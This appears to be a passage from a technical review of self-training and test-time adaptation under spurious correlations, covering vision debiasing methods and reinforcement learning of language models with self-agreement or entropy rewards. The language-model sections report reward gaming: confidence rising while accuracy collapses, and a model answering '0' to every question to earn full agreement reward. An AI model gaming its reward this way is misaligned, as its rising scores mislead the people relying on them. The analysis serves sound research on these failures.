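The result for biased teachers is surprising, because balanced images are the ones from which a model could learn that the background is useless for predicting the label. As with BagNet on the balanced CelebA images, the likely explanation is that many of the pseudo-labels on these images are wrong.

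With a biased teacher, average gain did not fall in 8 of the 40 combinations of dataset and model pair, so the pattern has exceptions. The counts also show only the direction of change, not its size.

### Retraining on confident examples

Liu, Dong and Lei propose a remedy that needs no group labels. After the student has learned from the teacher, they rank the unlabelled images by the entropy of the student's predictions, keep the most confident fraction, and retrain the student on the teacher's labels for those images. They also replace the usual cross-entropy loss with

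(1 − pᵠ) / q

where p is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's label and q is a setting between 0 and 1. This loss limits the penalty for strong disagreement. At p = 0.01, cross-entropy is 4.6, while the replacement with q = 0.7 is 1.4.

The improvements below are relative to ordinary weak-to-strong training, so a rise from 50% to 55% accuracy counts as 10%.

| Dataset | Biased teacher, balanced unlabelled data (average / worst group) | Balanced teacher, skewed unlabelled data (average / worst group) |
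|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 7.7% / 32.2% | 6.3% / 10.1% |
| BFFHQ | 3.1% / 3.6% | 5.5% / 4.1% |
| BG-COCO | 4.5% / 3.7% | 10.5% / 11.8% |
| ImageNet-9 | 11.2% / no worst group | 12.2% / no worst group |

Average accuracy improved in 67 of 70 comparisons. With a biased teacher on Waterbirds, using all the images instead of only the high-confidence ones lowered worst-group accuracy by 8.6 points, and going back to cross-entropy lowered it by 2.4 points.

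Selecting confident images helped the student here, whereas in test-time adaptation, selecting low-entropy images could increase reliance on colour. The confident images came almost entirely from the majority groups, so the selection discarded the images that contradict the correlation between bird and background. However, the biased teacher had mislabelled many of those images, while its labels for the confident ones were nearly all correct. Without examples whose labels matched the background but not the bird, the pretrained student could learn from both. The benefit depends on the student already having good features for the bird.

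Liu, Dong and Lei chose the fraction of images and the value of q by grid search. When they needed validation data, they set aside part of the balanced, labelled test data. Someone without target labels would have to choose these settings another way and might get smaller improvements.

### Rewarding a language model for agreeing with itself

Language models usually learn to reason better through reinforcement learning. The model samples several answers to a question, each answer gets a reward, and training makes high-reward answers more likely. For mathematics, the reward normally comes from comparing the answer with a known solution. When there is no known solution, the reward can be based on the model's confidence or the agreement among its answers.

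*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) rewards agreement among a model's own responses. For each test question, it samples 64 responses and takes the most common final answer as the pseudo-label. A response gets a reward of 1 if its answer matches the pseudo-label and 0 otherwise. The method repeats the vote as the model changes, much like self-training with frequent relabelling.

The table shows accuracy before and after training on each test's unlabelled questions. AIME is a school mathematics competition, MATH-500 is a set of competition problems, and GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions.

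| Starting model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9% → 40.2% | 46.7% → 83.4% | 29.1% → 27.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.9% → 23.3% | 60.5% → 80.5% | 31.8% → 33.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6% → 10.0% | 48.6% → 63.7% | 30.8% → 34.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9% → 46.7% | 82.3% → 89.3% | 48.1% → 53.0% |

Rewarding models for confidence gave similar early results. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*, Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used negative entropy as the only reward. Their Qwen-7B model matched or beat versions trained by standard methods on 60,000 labelled examples. The method in *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* minimizes entropy over the meanings of answers instead of their exact wording. It raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on mathematics tests from 33.7% to 51.6%.

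Zuo and colleagues attribute part of the method's success to what they call a lucky hit. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME, the initial majority answer was right on only 37% of questions, but 92% of the rewards were right, because wrong answers were scattered and most didn't match the wrong majority. The 92% figure makes the method look better than it is. Suppose the right answer is 12, and of ten responses, three say 7, one says 12 and the other six each give a different wrong answer. Six of the ten rewards are correct, but all six are zeros for wrong answers, and training reinforces only the responses that say 7.

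### What happens to the majority answer

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) derives how this reward changes a model's answers to a single question. If training fully optimized the reward at each round, it would multiply the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β), whether or not that answer is correct. Here β is the strength of the penalty for departing from the model's previous behaviour. With β = 1, a majority answer that starts with a probability of 30% would rise to 54%, 76% and 90% in three rounds.

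Under their theorem, the probability of the initial majority answer approaches 1. The theorem assumes that the majority answer never changes and that every update raises its probability. Real updates are only partial, so the probability rises more slowly, and it could in principle keep rising but level off below 1.

To test this, He and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, separately on each of 25 mathematics problems with an entropy reward. On 22 of them, training only increased the model's confidence in its initial top answer. Of the other three answers, two changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong.

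Training on many questions at once can also change a question's majority answer. In one experiment by Zuo and colleagues, the model's final average accuracy was more than 20 points above its initial majority-vote accuracy. That couldn't happen if each question settled on its first majority answer, so the majority must have changed on many questions. In an experiment by He and colleagues, training on any one of six problems with mostly wrong rewards corrected the model's answers to two other problems. They had picked those two from problems that sharpening was already known to correct, so the result shows that transfer is possible but not how common it is.

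### Early gains and later declines

Some of the early improvement is in formatting. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, trained models on entropy and related confidence rewards, and accuracy generally rose for about 20 steps before declining. For Qwen2.5-3B, they counted right answers on MATH-500 with and without the required format:

| Training steps | Right answer, right format | Right answer, wrong format | All right answers |
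|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 31 | 291 |
| 20 | 288 | 1 | 289 |
| 40 | 261 | 0 | 261 |

(The paper gives the last total as 235, which is the number of wrong answers at that point.)

A test that requires the right format would count 28 more answers as correct after the first 20 steps, although the model solved two fewer problems. Similarly, in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025), some of the largest gains came from models that had scored near zero because they didn't follow instructions. But models that already followed instructions well also improved, so formatting doesn't explain all of the gains.

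With longer training, the reward can rise while accuracy falls. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) reports runs on two small models in which confidence kept rising while accuracy on mathematics problems fell to zero. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), held-out accuracy collapsed at about the same time as the agreement reward suddenly jumped.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a model that, after 846 steps of majority-vote training, worked out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sugar, then gave "0" as its final answer. It also answered "0" to a question about a spinning wheel. All its responses agreed, so it received the full reward. This is the language-model version of collapse to one class. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports that models that collapsed under majority voting did about as well on other tasks as before,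 probably because their intermediate reasoning stayed largely intact.

Other failures come from the formula for the reward. He and colleagues found that rewarding the total probability of a response led to very short answers. If every token (a word or part of one) has a probability of 0.9, a 10-token response has a probability of about 35%, while a 100-token response has a probability of less than 0.003%. This reward therefore favors short answers even without any misleading correlation in the model's earlier training data.

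### Dependence on the data and the starting model

He et al. tuned five kinds of reward and found that nearly all settings eventually led to a decline on large training sets. The most stable run lasted about 1,000 steps. With only 32 or 128 problems, training stayed stable for 600 steps, but with 512 or more, the agreement reward rose while its accuracy fell. Training on 32 problems whose majority answers were almost all wrong still produced gains on other tests. The model memorized those wrong answers without changing much elsewhere, so stable training on a small set doesn't mean that its labels are right.

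The outcome also depends on the starting model. Under majority-vote training, almost all of the rewards for Qwen2.5-1.5B were wrong by step 200, while over 80% stayed correct for a version first trained on worked solutions. A base Llama-3.1-8B model failed by step 40, and further training before the experiment only delayed the failure.

Zhang and colleagues found that confidence rewards did little for models that had already learned to follow instructions. They attribute this to the models' low initial entropy, but Zuo and colleagues obtained large gains from such models with majority voting. Low entropy leaves less room for quick improvements in formatting, but it doesn't show whether the model's preferred answers are correct. Similarly, He and colleagues found that their base models collapsed sooner despite having higher entropy.

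### Reinforced answers and reinforced features

These language-model studies measure accuracy, agreement, entropy and the length or format of responses. They show that training can reinforce wrong answers, but they don't identify which features of a question led to those answers. The majority answer might be wrong because of a misleading cue, a gap in knowledge or an arithmetic slip.

*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) provides the closest evidence for a mechanism shared across questions. In its experiment, removing a direction of change that different problems had in common prevented collapse, and restoring it brought collapse back. This resembles the linear model, where updates from many images push the shared weight w2 the same way. However, the direction in the experiment had no link to a known cue that previously predicted the answer.

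*Beyond Majority Vote* (2026) comes closer to the original setting by testing models that answer questions about images after a distribution shift. The agreement reward lowered accuracy on open-ended questions below the unadapted model's on five of six shifts for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and on all six for InternVL3.5-8B. In one example, "hummingbird" lost the vote to "bird", a frequent but overly general answer that needn't involve a spurious feature.

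Sampling more answers wouldn't solve this. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish errors caused by sampling too few responses from errors that remain when the model's most probable answer is wrong. If a model gives the wrong answer 45% of the time and the right one 35% of the time, a vote over a few responses will sometimes pick the right answer, but a vote over 1,000 almost never will. They find that identifying the second kind of error generally requires outside supervision.

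Testing whether a model comes to rely more on a spurious feature would require planting one. For example, researchers could train a model on multiple-choice questions whose correct option is usually the longest, then reward agreement among its answers to unlabelled questions where length is random. If rewording the options to change only their length affected the model's answers more after this second stage than before it, the model would have come to rely more on length.

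## What reduces the risk?

Adaptation starts from the source classifier's predictions, so the best protection is a source classifier that relies less on the spurious feature. Other remedies add a second model with different biases, or choose more carefully which images to learn from. Each needs information that entropy doesn't contain, and can fail when that information is missing or wrong.

### Better features before self-training

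In contrastive pretraining, a network receives two altered copies of each unlabelled image, such as different crops, and learns to give the two copies similar features and different images dissimilar ones. In their study of contrastive learning and self-training, Garg and colleagues pretrained networks on source and target images together, trained them on the source labels, and then ran self-training on the target images.

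Their linear analysis explains why this helps. An alteration shrinks each coordinate by an independent random amount, and the learned features must be uncorrelated and equal in size over the pooled, altered data. Directions where the raw data vary widely therefore shrink the most. In the earlier simulation, the source classifier's spurious weight was nine times its signal weight. The average squared value in the pooled data is 10.5 along the spurious direction and 0.25 along the signal direction. Equalizing these values removes most of the spurious feature's advantage.

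It doesn't remove the feature, and the classifier still learns from source labels that the feature predicts perfectly. For the settings of that simulation, with the signal spread evenly over its coordinates, the paper's formula gives a classifier whose spurious weight is 1.7 times its signal weight. Target accuracy rises from 52% to 62%. Self-training then raises it to nearly 100%, but lowers it to 50% when started from the original source classifier. Rescaling the features also changes the later gradient steps, as changing the unit of shape did in the linear model.

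Garg and colleagues tested the combination on eight benchmarks. The table shows the average target accuracy and the target accuracy on four of the benchmarks: Living17 (unfamiliar subtypes of animals), VisDA (computer-rendered to real images), FMoW (satellite images) and Office-Home.

| Method | Average of all eight | Living17 | VisDA | FMoW | Office-Home |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source labels only | 48.9% | 60.3% | 20.9% | 56.5% | 9.5% |
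| Self-training | 57.0% | 71.3% | 38.0% | 56.8% | 10.5% |
| Contrastive pretraining | 62.4% | 74.1% | 63.5% | 61.8% | 22.6% |
| Both | 67.6% | 82.2% | 70.1% | 65.3% | 27.1% |

Self-training alone raised accuracy on all eight benchmarks, though by less than one percentage point on two of them, so it does not usually do harm under ordinary shifts. The result is weaker evidence about spurious features, because none were deliberately added to the benchmarks and average accuracy can rise even when accuracy falls for particular groups. The self-training method, FixMatch, also had more safeguards than the algorithm in the linear model, because it kept the labelled source loss and used strong augmentation.

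The pretraining needs to include target images. Networks pretrained on source images alone, even with self-training added, only reached about the same average as networks contrastively pretrained on both domains without self-training. A likely reason is that the signal and the spurious feature always vary together in the simulated source but vary independently in the target. Pretraining on the source alone can therefore merge them into one learned feature that no classifier on top can separate.

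This remedy suits a planned move to a new domain better than a stream of test images, because the network has to train from scratch on target images collected in advance. The proof that pretraining strengthens the signal also assumes that the spurious feature varies widely in the target.

### Correcting the source model

If the labelled source data are still available, one can also reduce the bias during ordinary training. *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement* (2026) proposes one method for this and lists results for several earlier ones on Waterbirds. Group DRO, which trains on whichever group currently has the highest loss, reached a worst-group accuracy of 86.5%, and the later CPT reached 93.5%. Both require a background label for each training image. JTT, which doesn't use these labels in training, reached 86.7%.

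All three figures are well above the 73.9% achieved by DeYO, the best test-time method in the earlier Waterbirds comparison. The gap is only a rough guide, because the networks differ and the debiasing results use the version of each model with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data. It still suggests that it is better to correct the source model first where possible.

Correcting a model's reliance on spurious features can take little extra training. *Let Samples Speak* (2025) reports a method that raised a vision transformer's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 67.1% to 89.1% with about two seconds of additional training. The method assumes that models favour strong features even when they are less predictive, so it may miss a spurious feature that is weak but widespread.

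Starting from a less biased model also improves accuracy after adaptation. In *Entropy Is Not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation*, Lee, Jung and colleagues trained a model for 200 passes, using only images whose predictions clearly depended on the bird's shape for the last 150. With this training, worst-group accuracy was 58.7% instead of 52.9% after Tent, and 77.7% instead of 74.2% after DeYO. They don't report the less biased model's accuracy before adaptation, so Tent may still have lowered it.

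### Two models with different biases

Co-training lets two models learn from each other's pseudo-labels. Jain and colleagues paired BagNet, which processes small image patches and tends to use colour and texture, with a network that is given only edges. Each model labels the unlabelled images. Both then train on a pool of each model's most confident labels, which can include the same image twice with different labels. This repeats with a growing share of the images, and then a new standard network trains on the combined labels.

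On the CelebA photographs, where hair colour predicted gender in the labelled data, co-training reversed BagNet's earlier failure:

| Use of the unlabelled photographs | BagNet | Canny edge network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.4% | 80.9% |
| Self-training, each model alone | 64.9% | 85.7% |
| Co-training | 91.4% | 89.6% |
| Co-training, with unlabelled data that share the correlation | 76.5% | 82.2% |

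The new standard network reached 92.0% accuracy, with 86.7% on non-blond women and 79.4% on blond men. The network trained on BagNet's own pseudo-labels reached 35.4% and 41.7% on those groups. Most of the gain therefore came from people whose hair colour contradicted the rule.

BagNet often mislabels these people by their hair colour, but the edge network's mistakes don't follow hair colour. By the rough calculation used earlier, BagNet initially labelled at least 38% of these images correctly and the edge network at least 62%. If both labelled every image, at least about half of the pooled labels would be correct, which would remove most of the reward for relying on hair colour. As each model improves, it gives the other better labels.

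Averaging the two self-trained models' predictions doesn't have this effect. The average scored 84.1%, slightly below the edge network alone, because BagNet had already learned the wrong rule and never received better labels.

Two models with the same bias would both label a blond man as a woman, and their agreement would make the error look more reliable. The evidence for this comes from ordinary STL-10 images without the tint. Co-training two standard networks gave a final accuracy of 61.2%, barely above the 60.5% from self-training one of them. Co-training the edge network with BagNet gave 67.3%.

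Co-training requires two networks and usually a third, but choosing the pair is harder. Edge detection worked because the planted bias was in colour. If the spurious feature were a hat, both networks could detect its outline. The benefit was also smaller when the unlabelled images contained no exceptions to the hair rule (last row of the table). BagNet still improved in that case because some of the edge network's mistakes contradicted the rule.

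### Destroying the object's shape

With only one model, one can test each prediction before learning from it. DeYO, short for "Destroy Your Object", checks whether a prediction depends on the object's shape:

1. Compute the prediction and its entropy, and skip the image if the entropy is too high.
2. Cut the image into a 4 × 4 grid of patches and shuffle them.
3. Run the shuffled image through the model, and record how far the probability of the originally predicted class falls.
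4. Skip the image if the fall is below a threshold.
5. Give each remaining image the weight exp(E₀ − E) + exp(fall), where E is its entropy and E₀ a constant, and take a step that lowers its entropy.

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 96% to "waterbird" for an image, and 90% after the image's patches are shuffled. The probability fell by only 6 percentage points, so the prediction probably relied on the water, and DeYO skips the image. If the probability had fallen to 30%, DeYO would have used the image.

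The fall in probability was much better than entropy at identifying correct predictions in the worst Waterbirds group. Lee, Jung and colleagues ranked the images from most to least trusted and averaged the error rate over all possible cut-offs. The average was 56.3% when they ranked by entropy and 14.8% when they ranked by the fall in probability. Using alterations that kept the object intact, instead of shuffling patches, reduced worst-group accuracy after adaptation from 74.2% to 60.8%.

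DeYO adds little computation. Processing 50,000 images took 114 seconds with DeYO, 86 with Tent and 72 without adaptation. Choosing DeYO's threshold is a bigger problem. On Waterbirds, a threshold of 0.5 gave a worst-group accuracy of 74.2%, but a threshold of 0 gave 58.8%, which is below the unadapted model's 64.9%. Lee, Jung and colleagues used different thresholds for different benchmarks, and such choices are hard to check without target labels.

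DeYO also assumes that shape is the reliable feature. Suppose the task is to tell wooden objects from metal ones, and the source contains mostly wooden chairs and metal lamps. Shuffling the patches destroys the outline of a chair but leaves the grain of the wood. DeYO would select predictions based on the spurious shape, because their probability would fall sharply, and reject those based on the material, because their probability would barely change. Training on the selected predictions would strengthen the bias. Lee, Jung and colleagues didn't test such a case, but they acknowledge that DeYO can reject correct predictions based on local features.

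### Lowering confidence in suspicious predictions

DualTTA, a 2026 method by Nguyen Phuong and colleagues, adds a second test to patch shuffling. It randomly changes the mean and spread of each channel in an early layer of the network, which alters an image's style more than its content. If a prediction changes when the patches are shuffled but not when the style is altered, DualTTA treats it as probably correct and lowers its entropy. If the prediction changes with the style but not with the shuffling, DualTTA treats it as probably wrong and raises its entropy. Raising the entropy pushes the weights away from that prediction, whereas DeYO would only skip it.

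| | ColoredMNIST, average | ColoredMNIST, worst group | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 63.5% | 20.1% | 81.8% | 62.9% |
| DeYO | 78.0% | 65.6% | 87.2% | 72.0% |
| DualTTA | 82.1% | 68.8% | 88.4% | 72.5% |

The gain over DeYO is clear on ColoredMNIST but very small in the worst-performing Waterbirds group. This could be because a change of style can alter a digit's colour, but water in the background may still look like water.

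Most of DualTTA's gain comes from better sample selection. Without the step that raises entropy, its average accuracy on ColoredMNIST was still 80.7%. Adding that step to EATA raised accuracy from 60.7% to 62.3%, which was still lower than with no adaptation.

DualTTA can also reduce accuracy under a shift that doesn't involve a planted correlation, even when it raises average accuracy across many shifts. One network's average accuracy over 15 kinds of image damage rose from 31.4% to 41.8%, but its accuracy on foggy photographs fell from 34.0% to 20.7%.

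### Removing a feature without retraining

Some recent methods correct the prediction directly instead of relying on many weight updates to reduce the bias. *Test-Time Adaptation by Causal Trimming* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) makes several copies of each test image, altered in ways that should preserve its class. It finds the directions in which the network's features vary most across the copies, and removes those directions from both the image's features and the classifier's template for each class. It also keeps a running average of the trimmed templates to make the result less noisy.

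In the linear model, suppose shape adds 1.2 to the logit of a high digit and a misleading tint subtracts 1.8. The logit is then −0.6, so the prediction is wrong. If the altered copies differ only in tint, the method finds the tint direction and removes it. The logit becomes 1.2 and the prediction is right, even though the weight on shape hasn't changed.

Liu and colleagues prove that trimming corrects a wrong prediction when the removed directions favour the wrong class and have a larger effect than the remaining ones, which favour the right class. They report better results than existing methods on five real-world datasets. However, if the alterations change brightness but never the background, the method won't find the background direction. If they also distort the object, it may remove part of the signal.

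*SegDebias* (2025) uses image segmentation at test time to reduce bias in the vision-language model CLIP. It had the highest worst-group accuracy of the methods it was compared with on both Waterbirds and CelebA. Average accuracy on CelebA fell slightly, which the paper attributes to removing shortcuts that still helped on many test images, so a successful correction can come with a small drop in average accuracy.

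### Anchors

An anchor limits how far adaptation can move the model. A common one is continued training on the labelled source data. This discourages collapse, because a model that assigns every image to the same class would do badly on that data. However, it also reinforces reliance on any spurious feature that works well on the source data, as in the CelebA experiments.

Strong augmentation can prevent a network from memorizing wrong pseudo-labels. When Garg and colleagues used self-training to update a whole network on a limited sample from their simulated domains, accuracy could fall more than 10 points below the level contrastive pretraining had reached. The network fitted confident but wrong labels and relied more on the spurious feature. FixMatch's augmentations helped to avoid this. However, as the example with two inks showed, augmentations that never change the spurious feature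 do not reduce a bias towards it.

Resetting the model to its original weights stops errors from accumulating over a long stream. In the linear domain where self-training lowered target accuracy from 66% to 54% in about 50 steps, resetting after every 10 steps would keep it from falling below about 61%. But accuracy would never rise above 66%, so not adapting would be better. In a domain where adaptation helps, frequent resets would also discard the gains. Lee, Jung and colleagues reset the model after each dataset, but Tent still lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds because the damage occurred within that dataset.

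Another option is to freeze the weights and adapt only the features passing through the network, as Dip and Etemad do in SPeaR. Their model kept its accuracy on undamaged images over long sequences of shifts. Freezing the weights preserves what the model had already learned, including any reliance on a spurious feature.

### A few target labels

Labelled target examples show that the source correlation no longer holds. In the linear domain with γ = 0.4, suppose each feature's weight is its average product with the true label, coded as +1 or −1. The shape weight is then 0.4. The tint weight would be zero with unlimited data, but with 25 labelled images its magnitude is typically about 0.2. The resulting classifier would have a target accuracy of about 79%, or about 95% with 100 labels. Self-training on unlimited unlabelled images had lowered accuracy to 54%.

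Real networks have many more features and would usually need more labels, but they may not need to relearn everything. *HSFM* (2026) freezes the main network and corrects only the layer that makes the final decision, on the premise that biased networks often contain useful features but combine them badly. *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) reports that editing a biased Waterbirds model with 10 cleansed images substantially reduced its reliance on the background.

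The features a network has learned limit how much correcting its final layer can help. When Garg and colleagues trained that layer on target labels, accuracy was about 14 points higher on contrastively pretrained networks than on networks without that pretraining. Self-training barely changed this limit. It mainly improved the target accuracy of a final layer trained on source labels, which a small set of target labels can also improve.

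### When confident examples help

Studies disagree about whether a model should learn from its most confident predictions, partly because they test different shifts. Lee, Jung and colleagues divided noisy photographs by entropy and by how far the predicted class's probability fell after shuffling. The unadapted model's accuracy was:

| | Small fall after shuffling | Large fall after shuffling |
|---|---|---|
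| High entropy | 9.9% | 33.7% |
| Low entropy | 33.5% | 49.1% |

On damaged photographs, low entropy was a useful sign of a correct prediction. Noise makes many images hard to recognize, and an entropy filter removes most of those. Adding only this filter to Tent raised average accuracy from 43.1% to 44.3%. The same change made almost no difference on Waterbirds, where confident predictions in the worst group were often wrong because of the background.

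The risk also depends on which model supplies the labels. In Jain and colleagues' CelebA experiment, BagNet lost accuracy when it trained on its own most confident predictions, but gained 22 points when it also trained on the edge network's most confident predictions. Confident examples also helped the student in weak-to-strong training, where the teacher stayed fixed and had labelled nearly all of those examples correctly.

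Filtering by confidence is therefore reasonable when something other than the suspected feature supports the labels. Otherwise, the filter can discard the exceptions that would have helped the model learn to ignore the feature. Keeping every image doesn't fully solve the problem either, because a heavily biased model mislabels many of the exceptions.

### Deciding whether to adapt

The best approach depends on the kind of shift, as *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* found, so the decision should start with what has changed:

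1. **Consider what has changed.** Blur and noise usually leave the link between class and background intact, and adaptation often helps. A new hospital, location or population may break such a link.
2. **Improve the source model first.** If the source data are available, reduce the known bias before adapting. If target images are available in advance, consider contrastive pretraining.
3. **Adapt a copy.** Keep the original model, adapt the copy on a stored batch, and check both for collapse. If a particular feature is under suspicion, vary it while holding the signal fixed.
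4. **Label some of the changed predictions.** Sample them separately from each group at risk. Suppose adaptation turns 15% of a group's predictions from right to wrong and 4% from wrong to right. About four in five of the changed predictions are then new errors, and 30 labels would normally be enough to reveal the problem.
5. **Deploy the copy only if no important group clearly loses accuracy.** Repeat the check as new data arrive. If there are no target labels and a source correlation may have broken, keep the original model.
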